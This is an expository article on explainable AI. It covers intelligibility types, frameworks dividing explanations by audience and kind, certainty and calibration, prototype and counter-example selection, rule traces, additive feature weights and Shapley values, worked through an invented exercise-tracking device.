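# Intelligibility types and reasoned explanations of machine learning predictions

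## What it means for a prediction to be intelligible

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for explaining what an AI model does, and the field that studies them. A model here is any procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an answer, such as a diagnosis, a credit decision, or the name of the person in a photograph. Each input variable, such as heart rate, is called a feature, and what the model received for it in a particular case is the feature's value. The answer is called the output or prediction, even when it concerns the present. Programmers write some models by hand as rules, while learning algorithms derive others from past cases. The learned models can be so large that nobody can follow by eye how the values led to the output.

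Consider an invented device, simple enough to work through on paper. It decides whether its wearer is exercising, and it has three features: body temperature, heart rate and pace, each on an arbitrary scale. It outputs "Exercising" if either of these conditions holds:

- temperature is above 5 and heart rate is above 1;
- temperature is at most 5 and pace is above 3.

Otherwise it outputs "Not exercising". Suppose the wearer has a temperature of 4, a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 2. The temperature is too low for the first condition and the pace is too low for the second, so the output is "Not exercising".

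Suppose this wearer has spent twenty minutes on an exercise bike. She might want to know what the device measured, how far she can rely on it, why it missed her workout, or what she would have to do to make it register one. "Your pace was 2" answers the first question and partly explains the miss. She would not learn from it that a pace of 4 would have been enough, or that her heart rate played no part in the result. Brian Lim and Anind Dey, researchers in human-computer interaction, sorted explanations by the user's question that each one answers, and called the resulting kinds intelligibility types.

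### From a principle to a list of questions

Intelligibility comes from work on context-aware systems, which sense their surroundings and act on what they infer, for instance by forwarding a phone call to whichever room you are in. In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), Bellotti and Edwards argued that such a system has to show people what it knows, how it came to know it and what it is doing as a result. Intelligibility is the degree to which a system lets its users understand those things. "Know" is shorthand for what the system has sensed or inferred, and Bellotti and Edwards put quotation marks around a system's "beliefs".

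Their everyday example is a thermostat. It displays the temperature it is set to maintain, so an occupant who feels hot while the display shows a reasonable setting can work out that the cooling has failed. If the thermostat were hidden or had no display, the machinery might run just as well, but the occupant could no longer tell a fault from a bad setting.

The example supports an argument for user control. An air conditioner can measure a room's temperature, but it cannot determine that the room is too hot for someone who has just come back from a jog. Bellotti and Edwards thought designers would rarely model such human and social facts well enough for a machine to act on them alone. The user therefore has to decide, and she can do so sensibly only if she understands what the system is doing or is about to do. They paired intelligibility with accountability, by which they meant users' accountability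 to one another when a system mediates between them. In one of their cases, a system at Apple played sounds when other people opened the shared folders on a user's computer, and some owners were disturbed to learn how often strangers did so.

Part of the essay criticized a software framework that Dey and two colleagues had proposed, which separated applications from the components that did their sensing and inference. Bellotti and Edwards objected that an application built that way has no access to its own reasoning and so cannot explain it usefully. Dey's later work with Lim at Carnegie Mellon University seems almost like a reply, since it aimed to make context-aware applications explain themselves.

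The 2001 definition does not specify which facts a designer should show users. Lim and Dey studied what users want to know, and in *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009) they found that users ask a wider range of questions than the applications of the time could answer. Those applications mostly showed sensor values or offered only Why and Why Not explanations.

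The wording of a question is an imperfect guide to what the person needs. A plain "why" can imply a comparison, because people typically ask for an explanation when something unexpected has happened and they had another outcome in mind. Lim and Dey thought Why Not explanations were important for that reason. The woman on the exercise bike may well ask "Why does it think I'm not exercising?" when she wants to know why the system didn't predict "Exercising". A "why" can also be a much simpler request. *Why these Explanations?* (Lim, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the person may only want to see the input values.

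Demand is also no proof of benefit, since a person can want an explanation that does her no good. (A separate 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and a colleague compared types by how well people then understood a system, and Why and Why Not came out best.)

Lim and Dey then built a software toolkit that generated answers to eight questions, and used it in Laksa, a phone application that told a user's contacts whether she was available. Laksa inferred availability from six factors, including her location, her movements and nearby sounds. In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, Lim and Dey (2011) phrased the questions plainly: What is the value? Why is it that value? Why isn't it Y instead? When would it be Y? What details affect it? What other values could it take? What would it be if conditions were different? How confident is the application? They added a ninth, Description,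 which told users what the terms meant.

Laksa illustrates that an intelligibility type is a question whose answer can take different forms. To explain why the user was "unavailable", the application listed the conditions that had held. To explain why it placed her at the office, it drew a map on which the circle around her estimated position overlapped the circle marking the office. It explained movement with a diagram of the phone's angle and vigour of motion, including the limits that the model applied, and sound with a bar chart of the evidence for and against "talking". The forms differed partly because the models did. Laksa used hand-written rules for availability, a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) for motion, and, for sound, a statistical classifier that adds up evidence.

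Even Lim and Dey, who invented the list of question types, had to choose which ones to include. They offered a type only where the user could act on the answer, either to improve the application or to change her own behaviour. Users could ask What If about availability as a whole but not about sound, since no user can meaningfully set the spectral entropy of a room. The answers also needed translating into plainer terms, so spectral entropy was renamed "pitch pureness". Lim and Dey dropped Why Not for settings that users had made by hand, such as the ringer mode, because the answer would have been trivial.

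### The eight types

By 2019 the list had settled into the following form, which applies to machine learning models in general and no longer depends on sensors or phones.

| Type | What the user wants to know | Asked about the invented device |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which values the model is working from in this case | What temperature, heart rate and pace did it register? |
| Outputs | What the model's answer is, and which other answers it could return | What can it report besides "Not exercising"? |
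| Certainty | How sure the model is of its output | How confident is it in "Not exercising"? |
| Why | Why these values led to this output | Why "Not exercising"? |
| Why Not | Why these values did not lead to another output that the user has in mind | Why not "Exercising"? |
| How To | What would have to hold for a chosen output to appear | What would it take to get "Exercising"? |
| What If | What the model would output for values that the user sets | What if my pace were 4? |
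| When | In which circumstances, or for which example case, an output occurs | Can I see a case that came out as "Exercising"? |

Lim and colleagues describe Inputs, Outputs and Certainty as questions about the system's state, and Why, Why Not, How To and What If as questions about its inference mechanism. Outputs now includes the old "What", which referred to the current value.

The meaning of "When" has changed. In Lim's 2012 doctoral thesis, a When explanation gave the timestamp of an inference, for example that the device reached "Not exercising" at 6.40 pm. The 2019 paper redefines the type as the circumstance, scenario or instance in which an outcome would happen, so an answer is now a whole example case. In Laksa, the plain-language question for How To also began with "when". Comparing these papers therefore requires going by the definition of each type rather than its label.

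The types overlap. Why Not compares the model's output (called the fact in the literature) with the one the user expected (the foil). If the answer is a rule ("your pace was not above 3"), the wearer also learns what to change, as they would from a How To explanation. A type can also serve more than one purpose. Lim and colleagues recall that users who wanted to know how an application would behave in a new situation sometimes used What If, and sometimes acted out the situation and then read the Why explanation. This makes it harder to infer the right explanation from the user's question. It is also part of the motive for the framework of reasoned explanations that Lim and three co-authors published in 2019, which starts from the reasoning a user has to do.

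A larger gap is that only one of the eight questions, Certainty, concerns whether the output is right. The device could answer all eight accurately about the woman on the bike and still be wrong about her. Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, had already met this problem. They distinguished explaining how a program reached an output from justifying the output, which means giving grounds for believing it.

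### Dividing by person and purpose

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, hold that intelligibility is valuable only insofar as it helps people reach their goals, so people with different goals need different kinds of it. On their view, a good answer to a question depends on who is asking, and this is missing from a list of questions alone.

They reach this view by way of a familiar argument that intelligibility costs accuracy. Take all the models that one might use for a task, and call that set M. The models that people can understand form a subset, I. The best model in I can never beat the best model in M, and since I is usually much smaller, insisting on an intelligible model will usually cost some performance. Zhou and Danks reply that the argument treats accuracy as the only goal that anyone has. Somebody who really does care about nothing else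 is right to be content with a black box, but most people around a system want other things too. (The inequality also allows for a tie. It puts a ceiling on the intelligible models without showing that they fall short of it in any given task.)

They sort people into three groups, using a face recognition system as an example. Engineers want to build or change the system. Users want to get something done with it, such as putting names to photographs. Affectees do not operate it but are affected by its outputs, as when it identifies one of them. They group people by goal rather than job title, so a member of the public who wants to understand the inner workings counts as an Engineer for that purpose. One person can move between groups or belong to several.

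Affectees can control at most what goes into the system, so they need difference-making intelligibility, which means knowing whether and how the output would have changed if the inputs had been different. This requires no knowledge of the algorithm. One can know that a system computes x² − y² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x − y by x + y. Zhou and Danks therefore think that even a deep neural network can be intelligible in this sense, since one can send it test cases and watch the output change. They caution that an input that makes a difference to the system need not be a cause in the world. For example, a symptom may change what a diagnostic model outputs, although removing the symptom would not cure the patient.

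Users need function-based intelligibility, an account of what the system is for and the conditions in which it works acceptably. Engineers need causal-process intelligibility, which covers the architecture, parameters, training data and internal states that they would have to change to improve the system. Deep networks almost never have this kind of intelligibility, at least with the methods available to Zhou and Danks in 2020, and companies may want to keep the details secret. Only Engineers need those details, so keeping them secret does not justify withholding the other kinds of intelligibility.

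Suppose an insurer lowers premiums for people whose devices log enough exercise. The woman on the bike is now an Affectee as well as a User. As an Affectee, she needs to know that a pace above 3 would have counted and that, at her temperature, no heart rate would have made any difference. As a User, she needs to know that the device doesn't work on exercise bikes, which none of the eight types quite covers. It also fails during a fever. With a temperature of 6, a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 0, it outputs "Exercising" for somebody lying in bed. She could find these limits by asking enough What If questions, but only if she already suspected them. The Outputs type covers what a system can report, but no type covers when to stop using it. This seems to be the main omission from the list that Zhou and Danks catch.

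Zhou and Danks also accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible, which many readers will resist. "The device counts you as exercising when your pace is above 3" is false as a general account of the rules, but for a wearer whose temperature never goes above 5 it always gives the right answer, and it is easier to remember than the truth. Zhou and Danks still recommend truth as the default, and most of their examples are simplifications that leave out irrelevant detail. But they judge information by whether it helps a person reach her goals. This creates a problem for whoever writes the explanation, who has to know in advance which conditions the user will never meet. The simple rule fails the first time the wearer has a fever.

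The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and parts of it are optimistic. According to the paper, function-based intelligibility takes little effort to provide because the design documents already contain most of what a User needs. This assumes that developers wrote such documents and tested the system properly. The treatment of Affectees is also rather narrow. A person who has lost her discount may want to know why an insurer is judging her by a wristband at all, rather than which input to change.

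### Dividing by the kind of explanation

That complaint fits into the scheme Yao (2021) sets out in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. Explanatory pluralism is the view that "explanation" covers several different things, each with its own standard of success, and that none of them replaces the others. Yao starts from an account of causation in the philosophy of science according to which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probabilities of Y's values. An explanation then identifies something that one could intervene on, and kinds of explanation differ in where the intervention would take place.

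The types of explanation differ in whether they concern how the model works or its social role, and in whether they concern a particular output or a general pattern.

| | Mechanism | Social setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular** | Diagnostic: what inside the model led to this output | Explication: what makes this output understandable to this person |
| **General** | Expectation: what the model tends to do, and what one can count on | Role: whether the model is fit for the position it occupies |

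Most popular XAI methods, including those that score each feature by its influence on an output, fall under Diagnostic. Yao wants people to call them "AI model diagnostics", so that nobody mistakes them for a complete explanation, and compares them to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators need the recorder because it preserves the state of the plane before a crash, but their report must also cover the crew, the maintenance and the industry's rules, and recommend how to prevent the next accident.

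The eight types mostly concern mechanism when compared with this table. Inputs, Why and Why Not are requests for diagnosis, and a How To that states the full rules supports general expectations. Explication is the condition that answers make sense to the person who receives them, so it does not correspond to any question. Lim and Dey were working on explication when they renamed spectral entropy, but their list has no entry for it. The list also omits role. Inspecting the rules could not settle whether premiums should depend on the device, or who reviews the case when it misses a workout. The insurer or a regulator has to answer for those decisions.

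Explication does not quite fit with the other three, since it describes how well an explanation gets across and they describe what it is about. Yao uses this difference to separate two tests, whether an explanation is accurate and whether it produces understanding. An explanation can pass one and fail the other. Yao is stricter than Zhou and Danks about how the tests relate, and holds that an explanation that satisfies its audience still needs to rest on an accurate diagnosis. Otherwise it may describe something other than what the model computed. By that standard, "you are exercising when your pace is above 3" is acceptable only if somebody has checked it against the actual rules and knows that it fails above a temperature of 5.

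## Inputs, outputs, certainty and similar cases

Explanations of the Inputs, Outputs, Certainty and When types show a user what the model received, what it returned, how certain the prediction was, or which other cases had the same result. They leave out the model's reasoning, so the user has to work it out herself.

### Inputs and outputs

An Inputs explanation would show the woman on the exercise bike a temperature of 4, a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 2. She has been pedalling hard, so the pace looks wrong to her, and she may guess that the device measures movement over the ground. Lim and colleagues describe people using Inputs explanations this way, scanning the values for anything surprising and then forming a hypothesis about what went wrong. They consider this inefficient because the list does not show which value mattered. It works here because there are only three values, but she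 would probably miss the odd one among three hundred.

An input to one part of a system may be the output of another. Laksa, the phone application that reported a user's availability, used place as an input to its availability rules, but it inferred the place from latitude and longitude. Someone who sees "Office" in a list of inputs may mistake this prediction for a measurement. Lim and Dey therefore let users ask about the inputs behind such inferences too. For sound, the answer might be that 48% of what the phone picked up was relatively silent and that the pitches ranged from 1,140 to 2,623 hertz, a range the user could play aloud.

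To keep the lists short, Lim and Dey left out some technical features of the sound. In one of their examples, Laksa classified the sound as music rather than talking, and the omitted features were among the strongest evidence for music. A user could have studied every value on the screen without seeing much of what the model relied on.

The listed values can also be inaccurate. For example, a gust of wind can disturb a thermometer, or a sensor can briefly lose its connection. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) points out that most explanations treat the values as reliable. Its remedy starts by drawing hypothetical readings from the range of likely error and recomputing the explanation for each one. The same method can show how uncertain the invented device's output is. Suppose the device registers a temperature of 5.1, give or take 0.2, with a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 2.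 If every temperature between 4.9 and 5.3 is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the true value is above 5, where the output is "Exercising", and a 25% chance that it is not.

An Outputs explanation includes the other answers the model could have returned. Lim and colleagues mention an activity recogniser that chooses between sitting, standing and walking. Knowing these options explains some errors, since the recogniser will always give a cyclist one of those three labels. The invented device has a similar defect because it cannot report that it is unable to tell. It shows "Not exercising" both when the wearer is at rest and when it has failed to detect exercise.

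Laksa showed certainties for the alternatives as well as for the current value, which is more useful than a plain list. If a model gives 50% to walking and 45% to standing, the user knows to consider standing, whereas no alternative stands out if the other 50% is spread thinly over ten activities.

### Three probabilities

Laksa's Certainty explanations gave percentages for motion and sound, and for place they gave the likely error in metres and the number of wireless access points that the phone had detected. The type originally covered only the confidence that a model attached to its own output. Lim and colleagues later found that people also reason with two other probabilities, and recommended supporting all three:

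- The prior is how common the outcome is in general.
- The conditional is how common it is among cases that share some chosen features, such as the rate of a disease among men when the patient is a man.
- The posterior is the model's estimate for this case, given everything it has received.

Suppose the device's maker replaces the hand-written rules with a learned model that outputs a probability. The maker has a log of 10,000 minutes from people who wore the device and recorded what they were doing.

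| Minutes in the log | Number | Spent exercising | Probability of exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All minutes | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% (prior) |
| Heart rate above 1 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% (conditional) |
| Heart rate above 1, temperature at most 5, pace at most 3 | 200 | 10 | 5% (posterior) |

The woman on the bike belongs to all three groups. Her heart rate alone makes exercise likely, at odds of 1,600 to 400, or 4 to 1. But a low temperature and a low pace occur together in only 10 of those 1,600 exercising minutes, against 190 of the 400 others, so the combination is 76 times as common when people are not exercising. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, divides the odds of 4 to 1 by 76. This gives odds of 1 to 19, or a 5% chance that she is exercising, so the device displays "Not exercising, 95% certain".

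None of the three figures is a mistake. The conditional depends on which features somebody chose to hold fixed, so a designer can make it say almost anything by choosing differently. The posterior looks more objective, but it is a conditional probability too, with all the model's features held fixed. It still leaves out whatever the model never received, in this case the bike. (With more features, few past cases or none will match exactly, and the model has to extrapolate from partial matches. The posterior is then an estimate rather than a count.)

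Priors are useful mainly for discouraging hasty conclusions. Lim and colleagues give the example of doctors, who should not be quick to diagnose a rare disease.

A stated probability is informative only if it agrees with how often the outcome occurs. A model is calibrated when the outcome occurs in a fraction *p* of all the cases to which it assigns a probability *p*. To check this, one groups past predictions by their stated certainty and counts how many in each group were right. Suppose a model has made 600 predictions at 90% and 400 at 70%. It is calibrated if 540 of the first group and 280 of the second were right. If only 200 of the second group were right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points in that group, and the average gap, weighted by group size, is 8 points.

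Calibration alone is a fairly weak property. A device that ignored its sensors and gave a 20% chance of exercise for every minute would be perfectly calibrated on the maker's log but useless. A calibrated model can also be consistently wrong for one kind of user. If the ten exercising minutes in the table's last row all came from exercise bikes, "95% certain" is accurate for the 200 minutes as a whole but wrong for every minute on a bike. Someone who often uses exercise bikes could reasonably conclude that the percentage is meaningless.

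*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of people who consulted a large language model on medical questions, reports a similar reaction. Several participants complained that they could not tell where the certainty values came from. Others noticed that the stated certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers" and became less willing to rely on it. The model may have been badly calibrated, but even a well-calibrated model is wrong in a tenth of the cases where it assigns 90% certainty, and nobody can tell the two apart from a handful of answers.

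### When certainty costs trust

Lim and Dey suspected that explanations could hurt an application with low certainty. In 2011 they ran a large controlled study of two applications, one that sensed location and one that recognised sounds, at varying levels of certainty. They examined how well people understood the applications and what they thought of them. Explanations helped when certainty was high, but did harm when an application behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. Wang and colleagues, including Lim, later summarized the result as a loss of trust that occurs even when the model behaves correctly.

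This is not obviously harmful. Suppose the sound application is calibrated and reports "talking, 55%". Somebody is talking, and the user thinks less of the application because its certainty was low. It would be wrong in 45% of such cases, so her lower opinion is fair even though this answer was right. Without the percentage, she would have trusted it too much and found out later. If the aim is for people to rely on a system only as much as it deserves, the explanation has succeeded.

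Showing certainty fails if the application is underconfident, for example if it is right nine times in ten when it states 55% certainty. It also fails if a user abandons an application that would still have done better than she does unaided, since 55% is a good score when there are many sounds to choose from. Users' opinion of the application could drop in all of these cases. Telling them apart requires the application's accuracy at each level of stated certainty and a record of what people did with its answers.

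A newer experiment, *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), found a similar pattern among pedestrians facing an autonomous vehicle, who trusted it more when it explicitly displayed high confidence. In interviews, twelve participants expected to trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, eight reported a decrease in trust, and four would trust it more only if the displayed percentage was high. One participant took the display as a sign of honesty but also said that percentages like 20% "make me question the vehicle's actions", which seems reasonable when the vehicle is only 20% sure it has detected a pedestrian.

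Explaining a system that is often wrong doesn't always lower people's opinion of it. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared a classifier that was right 76% of the time with one that was right 97% of the time. People saw no explanation, one that described the classifier well, or one that described it badly. For the weaker classifier, reported trust was the same with the good explanation as with none, and only the bad one reduced it. That is slightly worrying, because a classifier that errs on a quarter of its cases might deserve to lose some trust. The stronger classifier did best with no explanation. Its users reported equal trust under both kinds of explanation but followed its recommendations more often under the good one, so reported trust can differ from behavior.

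Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the uncertainty that users had to deal with. Their explanations present a score as the sum of each feature's contribution, and they shrink the contributions of unreliable features. In their wine-rating example, the alcohol reading could be off by one percentage point, so alcohol's contribution fell from 2.5 to 1.3, and other properties of the wine made up part of the difference. Users knew about the adjustment and could switch it off. The adjustment improved trust, confidence and decision quality. Showing the uncertainty improved understanding, but it took users longer and did not help them decide.

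In one version, Wang and colleagues trained the model itself to rely less on uncertain features such as the alcohol reading. In another, they changed only the explanation, so the model relied on that reading as much as before. Their simulations indicate that suppression can make an explanation match the model more closely across the values that an uncertain measurement might take, which is a sensible target when nobody knows the true value. It could still mislead a user who wants to know how the model used the reading it actually received.

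### Showing a case instead of a reason

The user of a When explanation reasons by analogy from a whole case. Lim and colleagues describe this as simpler but narrower than reasoning from probabilities, and they list prototypes, critique examples and counter-examples as the cases worth showing.

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, defines prototypes as cases that represent a dataset, and criticisms as cases that those prototypes represent badly. One way to find prototypes is k-medoids clustering, which divides the data into groups and uses an actual case as the centre of each. MMD-critic, which Kim and colleagues published in 2016, finds both prototypes and criticisms. It looks for a small set of prototypes distributed as much like the full data as possible, and it measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified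 Images* (2022) gives the formula for *n* cases *x* and *m* prototypes *z*:

$$MMD^{2} = \frac{1}{m^{2}} \sum_{i,j} k(z_{i}, z_{j}) - \frac{2}{mn} \sum_{i,j} k(z_{i}, x_{j}) + \frac{1}{n^{2}} \sum_{i,j} k(x_{i}, x_{j})$$

Here *k* is a similarity score, for example 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The first term raises the total when prototypes resemble each other, the middle term lowers it when prototypes resemble the data, and the last term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The algorithm starts with an empty list, tries adding each case, keeps the one that gives the lowest total, and repeats.

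In one example, the invented device classed four sessions as "Exercising": three runs, A, B and C, and a rowing machine session, D, which it included because the rower had become hot. B has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other runs, A and C have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and D has a similarity of 0.1 to every run. With one prototype, the total is 0.21 for B, 0.31 for A or C and 0.91 for D, so the algorithm picks B. It then picks D, the session least like the others, as the second prototype. Adding D lowers the total to 0.11, while adding another run would lower it only to 0.16, because B already represents the runs well.

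Whether rowing session D is a prototype or a criticism depends on how many examples fit on the screen. If the designer asks for only one prototype, D becomes the criticism. MMD-critic finds criticisms by subtracting each case's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to all the data. A large gap in either direction marks a region that the prototypes misrepresent. The gap is 0.225 for D, and 0.175 in the other direction for A and C.

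Lim and colleagues define critique examples differently, as cases of an outcome that lie close to the decision boundary, where the model's output switches. They cite Kim and colleagues for this, but the two definitions can select different cases. For example, a session with a temperature, heart rate and pace of 9 might resemble no prototype yet lie far from any boundary.

The formula also contains no model. The prototypes are a When explanation only if the designer groups the cases by the model's output. If she groups them by what people were really doing, the prototypes describe the data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows how easily the two are confused. It applies MMD-critic to the aeroplanes in CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs. The criticisms are planes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes, from which the survey concludes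 that most of the planes are passenger aircraft in the sky. That is a fair conclusion about the photographs, but the survey adds that the sky is "important for the plane", which doesn't follow if it means important to a classifier. The classifier might rely on the wings, and one would have to change the background to find out whether the sky matters.

A counter-example is a case that resembles the present one but received a different output. A program can find one by searching the stored cases with other outputs for the nearest. Suppose the device has stored two sessions that it classed as "Exercising". One differs from the session of the woman on the bike only in pace, which is 3.5 instead of 2, and the other differs only in temperature, which is 5.5 instead of 4. Both are 1.5 units away from hers. The first suggests that she was too slow and the second that she was too cool, and either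 change alone would have changed her output to "Exercising". If she sees only one of these sessions, she learns about only one of the changes. If that session also had a higher heart rate, she might think the heart rate mattered, although it made no difference.

### Cases that look alike only to a person

Two wearers might both have a heart rate of 2 and a pace of 2, but temperatures of 5.0 and 5.1. The device outputs "Not exercising" for the first and "Exercising" for the second, yet their Inputs explanations are identical on a screen that rounds to whole numbers. Each wearer is an excellent counter-example for the other, because the pair locates the threshold to within a tenth of a unit. But only someone who already knows that temperature has a threshold can interpret the pair this way, and the device looks broken to anyone else.

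Photographs are harder still, because the viewer has no numbers to compare. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) selects examples by altering images in small steps designed to make an image classifier fail. An image that the classifier still gets right after ten steps becomes a prototype, and one that it gets wrong after a single step becomes a criticism, which places criticisms near the model's boundary. In a comparison of selection methods, examples chosen this way scored 57.06, against 50.64 for MMD-critic and 49.36 for examples chosen by the classifier's confidence, which was apparently a poor guide to which cases were worth showing.

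The same comparison casts some doubt on the value of criticisms in general. MMD-critic's prototypes scored 53.18 alone, better than its prototypes and criticisms together. But in an earlier pilot study by Kim and colleagues, people classified cases most accurately when they saw both kinds of example, according to *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data to label. The two results may depend on the images or the task, and neither is a strong reason to add criticisms by default.

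One response to the problem of look-alikes is to measure similarity as the model does. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) does this for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Roughly, two cases are close if the trees tend to sort them into the same final groups. By this measure, temperatures of 5.0 and 5.1 could be far apart, and two runs with very different paces could be close. In the paper's tests, the criticisms were more unusual than the prototypes, most clearly in data on diabetes, blood alcohol and German credit. This is evidence that the selection works as designed, but it doesn't show whether a person would learn anything from the selected cases.

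If the model's own measure is used to find nearest neighbours, they may look unrelated to the person who has to learn from them. Adding a similarity score is unlikely to persuade her, and clinicians have been wary of such scores. A measure based on what people can see yields more readable examples, but those cases may not be similar at all by the model's measure. Examples can show the two wearers that the output changed, but the wearers need the rule to learn that temperature changed it and that the threshold is 5.

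## Why explanations: rules and weights

A rule-based model can provide the reason that examples leave out. A program follows a case through the model and records each condition the case meets in a list called a rule trace. The exercise device uses a decision tree that tests temperature first, then heart rate if the wearer is warm enough or pace if she is not. The woman on the exercise bike reaches the pace test and fails it, so her trace is "temperature at most 5 and pace at most 3".

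Any case that meets those two conditions is classified as "Not exercising", whatever the heart rate. The trace therefore leaves out heart rate, one of her three readings, but includes the thresholds, which an Inputs explanation lacks. It doesn't show how close her pace was to the threshold, since a pace of 2.9 and a pace of 0 produce the same trace.

A trace can also contain a condition that made no difference. Suppose a second wearer has the same temperature and pace as the first but a heart rate of 0.5. Her trace is identical. A temperature of 6 would have changed the first woman's output to "Exercising" but not the second's, because a heart rate of 0.5 fails the test on the other branch. Temperature appears in the second woman's trace only because the tree tests it first.

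Traces suit a single decision tree, but a random forest with 1,000 trees produces 1,000 traces for every case, and a neural network has no list of tests to follow. For such models, designers usually provide a feature attribution, a signed number for each feature that shows how far it pushed the output up or down.

### Weights that add up

Attributions are easiest to understand in a model that already works by addition. Logistic regression is one. It adds up a score for each case and treats the sum as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*):

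$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* is a feature's value, each *w* is a weight that the model learned, and *b* is a constant. A naive Bayes model arrives at a sum of the same kind by counting past cases. For an outcome *c*,

$$\ln\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(\text{not } c \mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(c)}{P(\text{not } c)} + \sum_{i} \ln\frac{P(x_i \mid c)}{P(x_i \mid \text{not } c)}$$

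The first term on the right is the prior, and each later term compares how common a feature's value is among cases with and without the outcome.

Suppose a hospital has a naive Bayes model that estimates whether a patient will need intensive care. For one patient it adds up these terms:

| Term | Log-odds | Running total | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Low oxygen | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
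| Low blood pressure | +1.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Age | +0.4 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Heart rate | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

A total of 0.8 means odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. Low oxygen did the most to raise the probability from 0.12, and her heart rate lowered it slightly. The weight of +1.5 for low oxygen is the natural logarithm of 4.5, because low oxygen is about 4.5 times as common among patients who need intensive care as among the rest.

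The terms add up in log-odds but not in probability. In the table, low oxygen raises the probability by 26 percentage points and low blood pressure by 29, although oxygen has the larger weight. Adding blood pressure first would make the increases 19 points for blood pressure and 36 for oxygen. A designer who converts the weights to percentages for lay readers therefore has to pick an order, which changes the percentage shown for each factor.

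Naive Bayes is called naive because it assumes that features are independent once the outcome is known. If the same infection usually causes both low oxygen and low blood pressure, the model counts one piece of evidence twice, and 0.69 is too high. The weights would still be faithful, meaning they accurately describe what determined the output.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a real example of such a sum, for a passenger on the Titanic. The prior chance of survival was 32%, and the model gave this passenger 67%. She was an adult travelling third class, and both facts lowered her chances, the first only slightly. Her sex was the only term in her favour, and it outweighed the other two. (She survived.)

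A sum like this also answers some What If questions. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) uses a model that classifies a passage's tone as positive or negative. A reader can subtract a word's weight to see what the model would predict without that word. For the hospital patient, subtracting the oxygen term leaves −0.7, or a probability of 0.33, which is the model's estimate if nobody had measured her oxygen. If somebody had measured it and found it normal, the model would have added a different term, probably a negative one, and the estimate would be even lower.

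In logistic regression, the size of a term depends on the baseline from which the feature is measured. Suppose age has a weight of 0.02 per year and the patient is 70. Age contributes +1.4 if it is measured from birth, but only +0.4 if it is measured from an average patient's age of 50, in which case the constant rises by 1.0. The prediction is the same either way, but age looks like a major factor in the first version and a minor one in the second. Measuring from the average is usually more helpful because it shows how the patient's age changes the prediction compared with an average patient's age.

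### One patient or every patient

The weights in a logistic regression describe how the model treats everybody, so they are a global explanation. The table for the hospital patient explains a single prediction, so it is a local explanation. Likewise, the exercise device's full pair of rules is a global explanation, and the trace for one wearer is a local one.

Weld and Bansal describe a family of models that easily gives both kinds. A generalized additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so a feature's contribution can rise and fall, and an extended version adds terms for pairs of features. Caruana and colleagues trained one with 56 components to predict whether a patient would die of pneumonia. Its curve for age is low and steady below 20, climbs quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. Weld and Bansal speculate that the jump and drop may occur because doctors treat people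 in their late eighties less aggressively and make a special effort for centenarians.

The same model had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors know that asthma should raise it. Caruana and colleagues concluded that the asthma patients in the data had done well because they typically received prompt and aggressive treatment, which the model had no feature for. It would therefore have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not received such care. A doctor who notices this can set the asthma term to zero, or the developers can add a feature for whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently and retrain the model.

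A reader going through local explanations one by one might have missed the problem, because the asthma term would be one small number among many and matter only for patients with asthma. But a global explanation can mislead about a particular case. Any global explanation of the exercise device should include heart rate, even though it was irrelevant to the woman on the bike.

### Dividing the credit when features interact

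Most complex models do not add up separate terms, so they have no ready-made weights. Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how much the output changes can provide weights, but this method can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko give the example of "1 or 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer at 1, so each gets a score of zero, even though together they determine the answer.

Their solution is to consider every subset of the features. It leads to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among the players in a game. Here the features are the players. Let *N* be the set of all *n* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in a subset *S* are known. The attribution of feature *i* is

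$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when *i* joins the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. So the Shapley value of *i* is the average change in output when *i* joins, over all joining orders.

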